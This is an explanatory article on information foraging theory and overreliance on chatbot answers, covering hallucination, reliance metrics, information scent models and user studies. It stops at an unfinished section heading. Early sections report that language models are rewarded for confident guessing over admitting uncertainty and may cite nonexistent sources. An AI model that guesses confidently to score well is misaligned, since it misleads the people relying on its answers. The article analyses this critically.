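# Information scent and unreliable chatbot answers: what information foraging theory says about overreliance on AI

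## What it means to detect an unreliable answer

People looking for information usually decide what to read and what to believe before checking very much. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card set out in the 1990s, describes how people choose where to look by following cues, such as the wording of a link, that suggest what they will get from a page and how much effort it will take. The theory was developed around document collections and the web, where people move from page to page, whereas an AI chatbot gives them a single written answer. That answer has its own cues, including cited sources, headings, bullet points, supporting detail and an assured tone, and researchers have begun to ask whether these help people tell wrong answers from right ones.

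Many people now have to judge whether a generated answer is reliable. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the links and look elsewhere too.

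### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, so that its output reads like a helpful response. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely word or piece of a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Unless the system runs a search, it doesn't look up facts at any point in this process. The model therefore generates true and false dates in the same way, with the same grammar and assurance.

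*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model will get some dates wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern points to a person's birthday, and the 364 wrong days look just as plausible as the right one. The paper proves a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

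Later training reduces such errors but also rewards some of them. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold stated in advance. At a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence.

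Training on people's ratings also rewards confident, fluent answers whether or not their content is true, because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer them to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but readers cannot see these signals in an ordinary answer.

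Many chatbots can also search the web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), ChatGPT searches either automatically, depending on the question, or when the user asks it to. The system retrieves pages and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer with links that the reader can open. Without a search, the model answers without retrieving any pages, and any reference it gives is also generated text, which may name a work that does not exist.

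The model still writes the sentences, though, and it can misreport a page, leave out what matters, or add material that none of the pages contain. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) suggests that the uncited sentences in searched answers probably come from training data. When a search turns up nothing decisive, the incentive to guess remains. A link lets a reader inspect a source, but it does not establish that the source supports the claim, as Biswas and Lin (2026) note in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*.

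### Accepting and rejecting answers

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), defines appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

These definitions are not settled. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three competing ways to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the studies compare only the final decision with the truth. Another ten ask people to answer alone first, and count only the cases in which the advice could have changed the outcome for better or worse. The reasoning is that someone who already had the right answer, and then saw the AI agree, has not detected anything. That is a fair point, but the method suits experiments better than ordinary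 chats, since people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

Overreliance is best understood as describing an outcome, without blaming the person. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, follows the AI and gets one of its rare wrong answers, they have overrelied, judging by the outcome, even though following the AI was plainly the sensible policy. Most studies also treat an answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, which suits a single fact such as a date better than a page of advice with one bad sentence.

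Discrimination matters most for detection. It is the share of right answers that a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers that they accept. To see why it matters, suppose a reader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, in no particular order, under four conditions.

| What the reader sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Good decisions out of 200 |
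|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80 | 60 | 20 points | 120 |
| A cue that raises trust in every answer | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 120 |
| A warning that lowers trust in every answer | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 120 |
| A cue that exposes errors | 80 | 30 | 50 points | 150 |

Tidy headings on every answer might produce the result in the row for raised trust, where the reader accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones but is no better at telling them apart. A general warning has the opposite effect. It cuts overreliance by a third, which an experimenter who measured only overreliance would see as a success, but it also makes the reader reject 20 more right answers. The warned reader accepts 100 answers, exactly as many as are right, and still makes 80 bad decisions.

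*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, called discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In this example, the warned reader's entire loss is discrimination loss when measured against a reader who perfectly separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

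Real chatbots are right more than half the time, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the acceptance rates stay the same. With plain answers, the reader makes 760 good decisions, accepting 720 right answers and rejecting 40 wrong ones. With the cue that raises trust in every answer, the reader makes 840 good decisions but accepts 70 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 60. As Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether people have got better at spotting errors or have merely agreed more often with a system that is usually right.

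Some researchers prefer a measure from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here H is the share of errors that a person catches, F is the share of true statements that the person wrongly changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The criterion separately measures how readily the person objects in general. Counting each rejected answer as either a caught error or a false alarm gives d′ values of about 0.59, 0.76, 0.51 and 1.37 for the four rows of the table. These values do not quite match the pattern from simple subtraction, because d′ gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The cue that exposes errors stands out on both measures, but a small gain on one may not appear on the other.

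General caution can still make sense. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. When acting on a wrong answer is that much more harmful than rejecting a right one, a warning that lowers trust in every answer may be worthwhile, even though it leads users to reject some right answers and doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

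The same confusion arose in research on false news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether fact-checks and media literacy tips also make people doubt accurate information. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, reports "discernment" and "skepticism bias" separately.

### Three conditions for a useful cue

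A cue can raise discrimination only if it appears in the answers people get, it differs between right and wrong answers, and people notice it and act on it.

An answer can mention a source without giving the reader anything to open. Biswas and Lin give the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline but doesn't link to it. In the recorded conversations they studied, 31.9% of the relevant replies invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address.

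To help a reader detect an unreliable answer, a cue must be valid, meaning that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If every answer comes with five links and neat headings, those features give a reader no reason to accept one answer and reject another. A cue that varies from answer to answer is no more useful if the variation is unrelated to accuracy. Mishra and colleagues tested such an uninformative cue in an experiment, and people followed the advice more often anyway.

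When a reader has only one cue to go on, discrimination equals the cue's validity multiplied by the difference in how often the reader accepts answers with and without it. Suppose citations appear in 90 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones, a validity of 40 points. A reader who accepts every cited answer and rejects every uncited one has a discrimination of 40 points, the maximum possible with this cue. A reader who accepts 85% of cited answers and 60% of uncited ones, a gap of 25 points, has a discrimination of 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 points. Discrimination is zero if citations are equally common in right and wrong answers, or if the reader accepts cited and uncited answers equally often.

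That calculation covers a reader who only glances at the citation. A reader who opens the link has more evidence, because the page may contradict the answer or not address it. Citations could therefore help readers who check them even if they are useless to readers who only glance, so evidence about one group does not settle whether citations help the other.

People notice and act on cues, but often on poor ones. Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) observes that cues strongly shape trust, though not all of them are directly linked to whether the content deserves it. Passi and colleagues say that users treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) finds that the features of AI explanations that predict a correct answer differ from the features that people trust.

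Most studies can test only some of the three conditions, so the evidence has to be judged against all three together. An audit of real answers can show whether citations are associated with accuracy, but not how readers react to them. Researchers can measure those reactions in an experiment with specially written answers, but the results don't show how often real answers supply a good citation.

### Two views of the generated answer

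One view is that generated answers remove the cues people once used to judge what they read. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, warned that such answers threaten transparency and provenance (the reader's knowledge of where a claim comes from). The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, gives the example of a medical question, for which an ordinary search might return links to a university medical center, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. A reader can compare these sources and learn over time which to trust for what. A chatbot blends them into one friendly, authoritative voice. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) similarly argues that merging several sources into a single narrative can hide disagreement between them while making the whole seem more coherent. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, add that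 the user cannot see what other answers were available.

Bender does not think links solve this. The summary discourages people from reading the pages under it, and an omission is hard to notice from the summary alone. Bender also thinks a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch its errors.

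The opposing view is that citations and layout now supply the missing cues, and that readers can use them with less effort than ordinary search required. OpenAI describes ordinary search as taking repeated queries and "digging through links" to find good sources. In a cited answer, the link sits beside the sentence it is meant to support, so the reader does not have to guess which of ten results bears on a particular claim. Headings and bullet points break a long answer into claims that a reader can find and check one at a time. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) promises direct citations "so you can easily fact check sources".

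In May 2026, Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced further changes to how Google's links appear, and 9to5Google's *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* describes two of them. Links move next to the relevant text, and on a desktop computer the name of the site or page appears when the pointer rests on a link, because people may hesitate to click when they are unsure where it leads. These changes restore some of what Bender says is lost, at least for readers who stop to look.

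Although these companies have products to promote, they are right that a link next to a claim makes it easier to check than a list of ten results does. But Bender predicts that most people will not check once they have a finished answer.

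## How information foraging theory models search by cues

Readers decide whether to open the link beside a claim based partly on what they expect to find and how long they think it will take. Information foraging theory is a set of mathematical models that predict such decisions, including which links people follow, how long they stay on a site and when they give up. Pirolli and Card adapted the models from biology.

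### Foraging for food and for information

Optimal foraging theory uses mathematical optimization to predict how animals feed. Pyke's *Optimal Foraging Theory* (2019) introduces the field with one of its classic models, Eric Charnov's 1973 patch model, which gives the best time for an animal to leave one patch of food for another. For a bird that eats berries, each bush is a patch. The first berries on a bush come quickly, and each later one takes longer to find. If the bird stays until it has eaten the last berry, it wastes time it could have spent on a fresh bush, but if it leaves after the first few, it spends most of its day flying.

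Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, noted that useful information, like food, comes in clumps, in places such as libraries, databases and news services. They likened running a search to a wolf going after its prey, and setting up a filter that picks out new documents as they arrive to a spider building a web and waiting. They had also watched market analysts pass references to one another so that nobody missed important reports, and they compared this to people hunting in groups when food is uncertain.

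In both cases, the theory supposes that the forager behaves so as to get the highest rate of gain:

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value gained, T_between is the time spent moving between patches, and T_within is the time spent inside them. The value is energy for an animal and, for a person, information that helps with a larger task, such as choosing a graduate school or planning for retirement. A document that is valuable to one reader may therefore be worthless to another.

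Pirolli and Card accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for a choice that is good enough given what they know. They do not assume that people calculate R, but use the best possible rate as a benchmark for well-adapted behavior.

### When to leave a patch

Under Charnov's marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its current yield drops to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Suppose a person planning a trip finds eight useful facts in the first minute on a website, six in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth, and that every other site is just as good. The table shows the overall number of facts per minute for three travel times between sites.

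| Minutes on each site | Facts found there | Rate if the next site is 30 seconds away | Rate if it is 2 minutes away | Rate if it is 8 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 14 | **5.60** | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 18 | 5.14 | **3.60** | 1.64 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.44 | 3.33 | **1.67** |
| 5 | 21 | 3.82 | 3.00 | 1.62 |

When the next site is two minutes away, it's best to stay for three minutes, which brings in an average of 3.6 facts a minute. A fourth minute would add only two facts, fewer than the person gets on average by moving on. It's best to leave after two minutes if the next site is 30 seconds away, and after four minutes if it is eight minutes away. The easier it is to reach other patches, the less time a forager should spend in the current one.

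Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists the rule's assumptions, which include that the forager already knows how rich each type of patch is, recognizes the type on arrival and doesn't use anything it learns along the way. Eliassen (2009) asks how a forager can know the average rate for its habitat, or even its own current rate when food turns up at random. It needs either experience or inborn expectations. A person on an unfamiliar website has the same problem, and later versions of information foraging theory address it by letting the person's expectations change from page to page.

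### Enriching a patch

People can also rearrange their surroundings to raise their rate of gain. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999), the fullest early statement of the theory, includes this "enrichment" in its patch models. Enrichment either shortens the trip between patches or increases what a patch yields per minute.

In their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card worked through an example using Scatter/Gather, an experimental browser for very large document collections. Scatter/Gather sorted a collection into about ten clusters of similar documents and showed a few typical words and titles for each. A user could pick some clusters and have the program sort their contents into ten new clusters, or open one cluster, read through its list of titles and save the relevant documents. Relevant and irrelevant titles were mixed in no particular order, so the user found relevant ones at a steady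 rate throughout the list. Pirolli and Card showed how that rate would change if the program listed the titles most likely to be relevant first.

In an invented example, a user takes 30 seconds to reach a cluster of 100 titles, 20 of them relevant. Reading each title takes two seconds, and saving a relevant document takes another five. Going through the whole unsorted list takes 330 seconds and yields 3.6 relevant documents a minute. If sorting puts 16 of the 20 relevant titles among the first 40, a user who reads only those 40 spends 190 seconds and finds 5.1 relevant documents a minute. Reading the other 60 titles would yield the last four at only 1.7 a minute. The user finds relevant documents faster by leaving after 40 titles, even though this misses four of them, so stopping early isn't necessarily a sign of laziness.

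### What to include in the diet

The diet model describes which items are worth a forager's time. Each item has a profitability, which is its value divided by the time it takes to handle. The forager ranks items by profitability and includes them from the top down, stopping when the next item is less profitable than the average rate of gain from the better items alone.

Suppose a thorough report is worth ten points, a forum thread is worth three, and each takes two minutes to read. The report's profitability is 5 points a minute and the thread's is 1.5. If the reader finds a report after every three minutes of searching, reports alone bring in ten points every five minutes, or 2 a minute, so the reader should ignore the threads. If finding a report takes eight minutes, reports bring in only 1 point a minute, and the threads become worth reading. The number of threads makes no difference to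 either decision. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which a person with better things to do should ignore however much of it arrives.

The model therefore predicts that people become pickier as their surroundings get richer. In *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, Pirolli (1997) looked for this pattern among eight people using Scatter/Gather to search 742,833 documents. For each of 533 selections, Pirolli compared the average relevance score of all clusters on the screen with the highest score among the clusters the person passed over. The two rose together very closely, as the model predicts. However, the passed-over clusters also count toward the average, which weakens the support for the model because the two figures would tend to rise together even if people picked clusters at random.

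### How the scent formula works

Both the patch model and the diet model require people to judge the value of things they have not yet seen. A person choosing between two links, for example, has only a few words to go on. The theory calls this judgment information scent. *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs* (Card, Pirolli and colleagues, 2001) defines it as an "(imperfect) perception of the value, cost, or access path of information sources" (quoted in *Cognitive Models for Web Design*).

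Pirolli tried three ways to quantify this idea. The first counted the words that a cluster's summary shared with the user's query. The second measured whether the words in the summary and the query tend to occur in similar contexts. The third used spreading activation, a theory of memory in which attending to one idea makes related ideas more active in the mind. All three predicted 151 recorded choices much better than chance. Counting shared words did surprisingly well, but it could not rank the 56% of clusters that shared no words with the query against one another. The other two methods gave every cluster a usable score.

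Later models developed the version based on spreading activation. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, give the activation of a word i in the reader's goal as:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is the word's activation before the person reads the link. Wⱼ is the attention that the person pays to word j in the link, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of association between that word and the goal word. The scent of the whole link is the sum of the activations of all the goal words:

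Scent = Σᵢ Aᵢ

The goal stays the same while a person compares links, so Fu and Pirolli set Bᵢ to zero. This leaves attention multiplied by association.

The association strengths come from counting words in large collections of text. Sⱼᵢ is very nearly what linguists call pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

Sⱼᵢ ≈ log [ P(i and j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

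Suppose that "medical" appears in one of every 500 short stretches of text and "patient" in one of every 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch out of 500,000. If they instead appear together in one out of 25,000, which is 20 times as often, their association strength is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Unrelated words have a strength of about zero, and words that appear together less often than chance would predict have a negative strength. Fu and Pirolli can calculate these strengths before anyone starts searching, without adjusting them to fit the behavior they want to predict.

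Attention fades over the course of a link's label:

Wⱼ = W × e^(−dn)

Fu and Pirolli set W to 0.1 and d to 0.2, which they found worked well. They describe n as the number of words in the link, but they also intend total attention to level off as links get longer, and that happens only if n is each word's position. The first word then gets a weight of 0.082 and the fourth 0.045, and words beyond about the twentieth add almost nothing.

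The original example is a person looking for "medical treatments for cancer" who sees a link containing the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". The model ignores very common words such as "for". The table compares this link with an invented one labelled "cancer zodiac sign dates". The association strengths are also invented.

| Word in the link | Attention | Strength with "medical" | Strength with "treatments" | Strength with "cancer" | Contribution to scent |
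|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | 0.082 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.41 |
| patient | 0.067 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.54 |
| dose | 0.055 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 |
| beam | 0.045 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| **Total for the first link** | | | | | **1.42** |
| cancer | 0.082 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.90 |
| zodiac | 0.067 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| sign | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| dates | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total for the second link** | | | | | **0.96** |

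The first link has the stronger scent even though it contains none of the goal's words. The second contains "cancer", which scores highly because the formula gives extra weight to exact matches, but its other words add almost nothing.

The model does not assume that people always choose the link with the strongest scent. It gives each link a probability that depends on its competitors:

P(link) = e^(scent of the link / τ) / Σ e^(scent of each link / τ)

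The noise setting τ represents how erratic people's choices are. At Fu and Pirolli's setting of 1, a person would choose the first link 61% of the time. They estimate that real scent scores probably run as high as 200, so people would usually favor one link more strongly than in this example.

### Testing the model on people

SNIF-ACT is a computer program that simulates a person browsing the web. It is built on ACT-R, a general model of human thought and memory, and uses the scent formula to decide what to do on each page. Fu and Pirolli tested two versions.

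Version 1.0 assumes that people evaluate every link on a page before choosing one. The researchers tested it on recordings from the study by Card and colleagues, who tracked people's keystrokes and eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The eight recorded sessions came from four people doing two tasks each, although Fu and Pirolli's summary describes them as eight participants. One task was to find a shop selling a set of four posters for the film *Antz*, and the other was to find the date of a comedy group's visit to a university and a photograph of the group. Whenever the program's choice differed from the person's, the researchers put the program back on the person's path so that both always faced the same page.

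People followed 91 links in these sessions. They chose the link that SNIF-ACT ranked first 19 times and the one it ranked second 15 times. Fu and Pirolli compared this with a model that ranked links only by their position on the page. People chose the first link on the page twice and the second three times, though they favored links near the top over those near the bottom. Scent predicted their choices significantly better than position did.

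The evidence on when people leave a site was much weaker. According to the theory, they should leave when its scent falls. Average scent did drop on the last page before people left, and some of them said things like "maybe I should try another search engine". But there were so few departures that a drop of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.56).

Version 2.0 drops the assumption that people read every link. It goes down the page one link at a time and, after each, weighs up reading another link, clicking on the best one so far and going back to the previous page. Reading on loses value as the number of links already read grows, since each new link takes time and is less likely to change the choice. The value of going back is:

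U(back) = average scent of previous pages − average scent of the links read so far − cost of going back

This is close to Charnov's rule, with scent in place of actual yield. It also gives one answer to Eliassen's question about how a forager can know the average for its surroundings, because the program builds its expectations from the pages it has already visited.

Fu and Pirolli illustrate the rule with an imaginary page. The scent of its links falls steadily from 10 for the first link to 2 for the fifth, and every later link also has a scent of 2. Previous pages averaged 10, and the rule subtracts 5 for going back. After the first link, the value of going back is therefore 10 − 10 − 5 = −5. After four links, the program is more likely to click on the best link so far, which is the first one, than to read another. If it keeps reading, the page's average drops to 4.5 by the eighth link,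 which raises the value of going back to 0.5. At about this point, going back becomes the most likely choice.

The data for the second test came from 74 people who worked unobserved, wherever they liked. Thirty searched Yahoo's help pages and 44 searched ParcWeb, the Palo Alto Research Center's internal website. There were 16 questions across the two sites, such as how to stop spam in a Yahoo account or where to download an expense report. Fu and Pirolli compared the number of times people clicked on each link with the number of times each model selected it. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in people's behavior that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

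| Behavior | Position model | SNIF-ACT 1.0 | SNIF-ACT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing links on Yahoo | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Choosing links on ParcWeb | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Going back on Yahoo | – | – | 0.80 |
| Going back on ParcWeb | – | – | 0.73 |

The position model in this test also used scent. The number of links read determined when it stopped, and it then clicked on the one with the strongest scent. Version 2.0's advantage over it therefore shows that scent also affects how far down the page people read. Most of the links that version 1.0 chose and people did not were near the bottom of the page. People had probably never looked there because they had already found something good enough.

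Version 2.0 also failed where people did. Fu and Pirolli let the models browse freely, without returning them to a participant's path. On the ParcWeb question about finding a particular set of slides, 87% of people reached the right page, compared with 71% of version 2.0's runs and 10% of the position model's. On four other ParcWeb questions, neither people nor version 2.0 ever found the right page, but version 1.0 found it in 7% to 24% of its runs.

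These are strong results for a formula whose association strengths come from word counts, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers excluded the least visited pages and any session in which people used the site's search engine. Every participant had a specific question and knew which site to search. Because participants stayed on one site, the formula's good fit to data on going back a page does not show whether falling scent also makes people leave a site.

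Weak scent can make a search much longer. Fu and Pirolli draw on Pirolli's 2005 analysis, which treats browsing as a search through a branching tree. With perfect scent, a reader takes the right link every time and reaches a page five clicks away in five clicks. If the reader explores an average of two links from every page, the search may cover 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 pages. This is why website designers took an interest in the theory. *Using Information Scent to Model User Information Needs and Actions on the Web*, by Chi, Pirolli and colleagues, sets out methods for predicting people's paths from their goals and for inferring their goals from their paths. Bloodhound, a related program, uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how many visitors will find what they came for.

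### Relevance without truth

No part of the scent formula represents truth. In Pirolli's account, activation represents the odds that a word is relevant, given the words around it. If the link with "patient" and "dose" led to a page of correct radiation doses and someone replaced them with dangerous ones, the link's scent would still be 1.42, because its words wouldn't have changed. Applying the formula to the page's text wouldn't help much either. "This dose cures cancer" and "this dose never cures cancer" would get nearly the same score, because "never" has little association with any word in the goal. Association strengths can even grow as a falsehood spreads, since every page that claims a certain fruit cures cancer makes the fruit's name and "cancer" occur together more often.

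Information foraging theory can take truth into account, because the value G in the rate of gain can be whatever matters to the person's task. A researcher could therefore count only correct facts. In the Scatter/Gather studies, however, people had to collect relevant documents, and in the SNIF-ACT tests success meant reaching the right page. Nobody had to decide whether a page was wrong. If only correct facts count, readers also need a way to tell which facts are correct, which the scent formula doesn't provide. Unlike a bird, which can tell whether it has swallowed a berry, a reader may count a false fact as a gain.

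People who follow scent can still find accurate information when most of the relevant pages are accurate, as they presumably were on Yahoo's help site. In that case, the accuracy comes from the site. If a true page and a false page on the same subject have equally strong scent, scent doesn't help people tell which is true.

### Scent cues and credibility cues

A scent cue, such as a link's title, points to content that a person has not yet seen and affects whether they go and look at it. A credibility cue, such as an assured tone, affects whether they believe the content they are viewing. A scent cue can be excellent at guiding people to content without helping them judge whether it is true. Some features serve as both kinds of cue, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one role for evidence about the other.

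Headings are scent cues for the text below them. Fu and Pirolli describe a 2005 study by Blackmon, Kitajima and Polson in which people scanned a page's headings for the part closest to their goal. When one heading had a strong scent, people tended to focus on the links under it and ignore the rest of the page. SNIF-ACT cannot reproduce this behavior because it does not account for page layout. Apart from helping readers find the right paragraph, headings can also work as a credibility cue if readers take a well-organized page as a sign of a careful author.

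Bullet points provide less scent. The mark is the same for every item, so it doesn't help readers choose which item to read, although the first few words after it may. Bullet points make items easier to find, but otherwise they mainly tidy the layout, which may make them a credibility cue.

A cited source can serve as both a scent cue and a credibility cue. A linked title is a scent cue for the page it leads to, and the formula applies to it as to any other link. The name of a respected publisher, or the mere presence of a citation, can also lead readers to trust a claim without opening the source. A source named without a link works mainly as a credibility cue.

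### When people do not follow scent

Scent does not explain everyone's behavior, even when they are moving between web pages. In *Challenging information foraging theory*, Vigo and Harper (2013) studied people who use screen readers, programs that read pages aloud. These users usually hear links one after another and can't glance over dozens of them as a sighted person can. On a badly built page, the program may be unable to read some of the content.

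When these users ran into trouble, they sometimes clicked on links with weak scent on purpose. They also fled from useless or inaccessible content and went back to a page that served as a shelter. Vigo and Harper conclude that people in such situations are driven by the need to gain autonomy and escape the current patch, rather than by scent or utility. Existing models left these tactics out, so researchers were liable to dismiss them as odd exceptions.

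Part of this behavior fits the theory. A page that someone can barely use yields almost nothing per minute, so leaving it is consistent with Charnov's rule. The deliberate clicks on weak links are harder to explain, since SNIF-ACT predicts that people will seldom choose such links when better ones are available. Vigo and Harper (2014), in *A snapshot of the first encounters of visually disabled users*, observed beginners over two months and found that they gradually replaced last-resort tactics with more sophisticated ways of exploring. How closely people follow scent may therefore depend partly on how well they can navigate a page.

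## Where the theory fits generated answers and where it fails

A chatbot user has fewer places to go than the web users whom Fu and Pirolli or Vigo and Harper observed. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour consider how much of information foraging theory still applies. Their paper is a thought experiment that draws on earlier studies and early observations from their lab, and they call its hypotheses "preliminary and un-verified".

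They compare two imaginary people who want to learn about mutual funds. Webby types "mutual funds" into a search engine, skims the titles and snippets, opens a page that looks useful and returns to the results when she has had enough of it. Chad asks ChatGPT "What are mutual funds?" and reads the reply. If he finds it too hard to understand, he asks for simpler terms. If he doubts a claim, he asks the chatbot for evidence or checks elsewhere.

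### What carries over from the web

Webby and Chad both start by putting a goal into words and revise it as they learn. Both also weigh value against effort, Webby using the snippets and Chad using the reply's first few lines, structure and length. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour therefore expect the theory's central idea, that people try to get the most value for their effort, to hold for chatbots too.

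That idea is hard to refute on its own, because almost any behavior looks like a sensible saving of effort once an observer has decided what the person values. The patch and scent models are easier to refute because they predict which link people will choose and when they will leave, but these models fit chatbot use less well.

### What changes in a chat

Webby can type two words into a search engine and see what comes up, whereas Chad has to tell the chatbot what he wants to know. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour expect this to make asking a chatbot more work than searching. They and other researchers later tested part of this idea in *To Google or To ChatGPT?* (Kumar, Prol and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 students in India learned one JavaScript concept with ChatGPT and another with Google and YouTube, with 15 minutes for each.

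Bare keywords made up 42% of the students' web queries but only 4% of their ChatGPT prompts. Students spent an average of 26% of their time locating information with ChatGPT, which included writing prompts, and 22% on the web. This difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the researchers report no statistical test of it, and for the harder concept the figure was 24% with either tool. Nearly half the students also started by giving ChatGPT the wording of the study's learning objectives, which takes little effort compared with writing a full question.

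A second difference is that a chat has no clear borders. A website consists of separate pages, but each new reply in a chat extends the same long page. Follow-up questions also make it hard to treat each question and answer as a separate small patch. In the students' chats, 47% of prompts followed up on something earlier, compared with 33% of web queries.

Answers in a chat are also hard to find again. Webby can bookmark a page, but Chad may get a different answer to the same prompt, so he has to scroll back through his chat history. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this scrolling took up some of the students' time, though they did not measure it separately. The instability can also help people detect errors. When Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays from the same model, they could tell from the disagreement alone that at least two were wrong.

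The fourth difference is that Webby sees a page of results and knows roughly what she gives up by reading one of them, while Chad sees one answer and has no sense of what he is giving up. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour therefore expect chatbot users to end up with a narrower diet of information.

Some evidence supports this. On a quiz about the harder concept, scored from −8 to +8, students who had used ChatGPT averaged −0.69 and those who had used the web averaged 2.0. Scores for the easier concept did not differ significantly. Errors by ChatGPT probably don't explain the gap, because it had explained both concepts correctly in pilot tests. Kumar and colleagues suspect that narrow questions led students to miss the broader context. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) likewise reports experiments in which people learned less deeply from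 generated summaries than from an ordinary search. Both findings concern what people fail to learn, which is a different problem from believing something false, though people who see only one source also can't notice when another disagrees with it.

### Trust in place of scent

The last difference matters most for detecting errors. Webby can judge each link before she opens it, but Chad has nothing to judge until the chatbot has replied. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour propose that he relies on trust instead, which they define as an expectation of value and cost formed from reputation and past experience. Trust affects both what Chad expects from a prompt and how much effort he will put into checking the reply.

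Trust is a poor substitute for scent in one respect, because it applies to the chatbot as a whole while scent varies from link to link. Trusting the chatbot more therefore doesn't help users tell its accurate answers from its inaccurate ones. Trust helps only if it varies with the chatbot's accuracy, as when someone has learned to rely on it for grammar but not for birthdays.

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people health questions and an interface that combined web search with AI chat. Kilian (2025), summarizing the study in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2025*, reports that trust and confidence drove people's choice of tool, as the hypothesis would suggest. Chat also often raised their confidence when their results were incorrect.

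Sebastian (2025), in *Reframing Information-Seeking in the Age of Generative AI*, objects that foraging theory treats people as rational maximizers and ignores how identity shapes their trust in sources. Queer and racialized people, for instance, often meet information that erases or misrepresents them. If Sebastian is right, two people who have had the same success with a chatbot may still trust it to different degrees, because trust involves more than estimating a source's value and the time and effort it takes to use.

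Kumar and colleagues did not measure trust or give students wrong answers, so their study leaves this hypothesis untested.

### Is a generated answer a patch?

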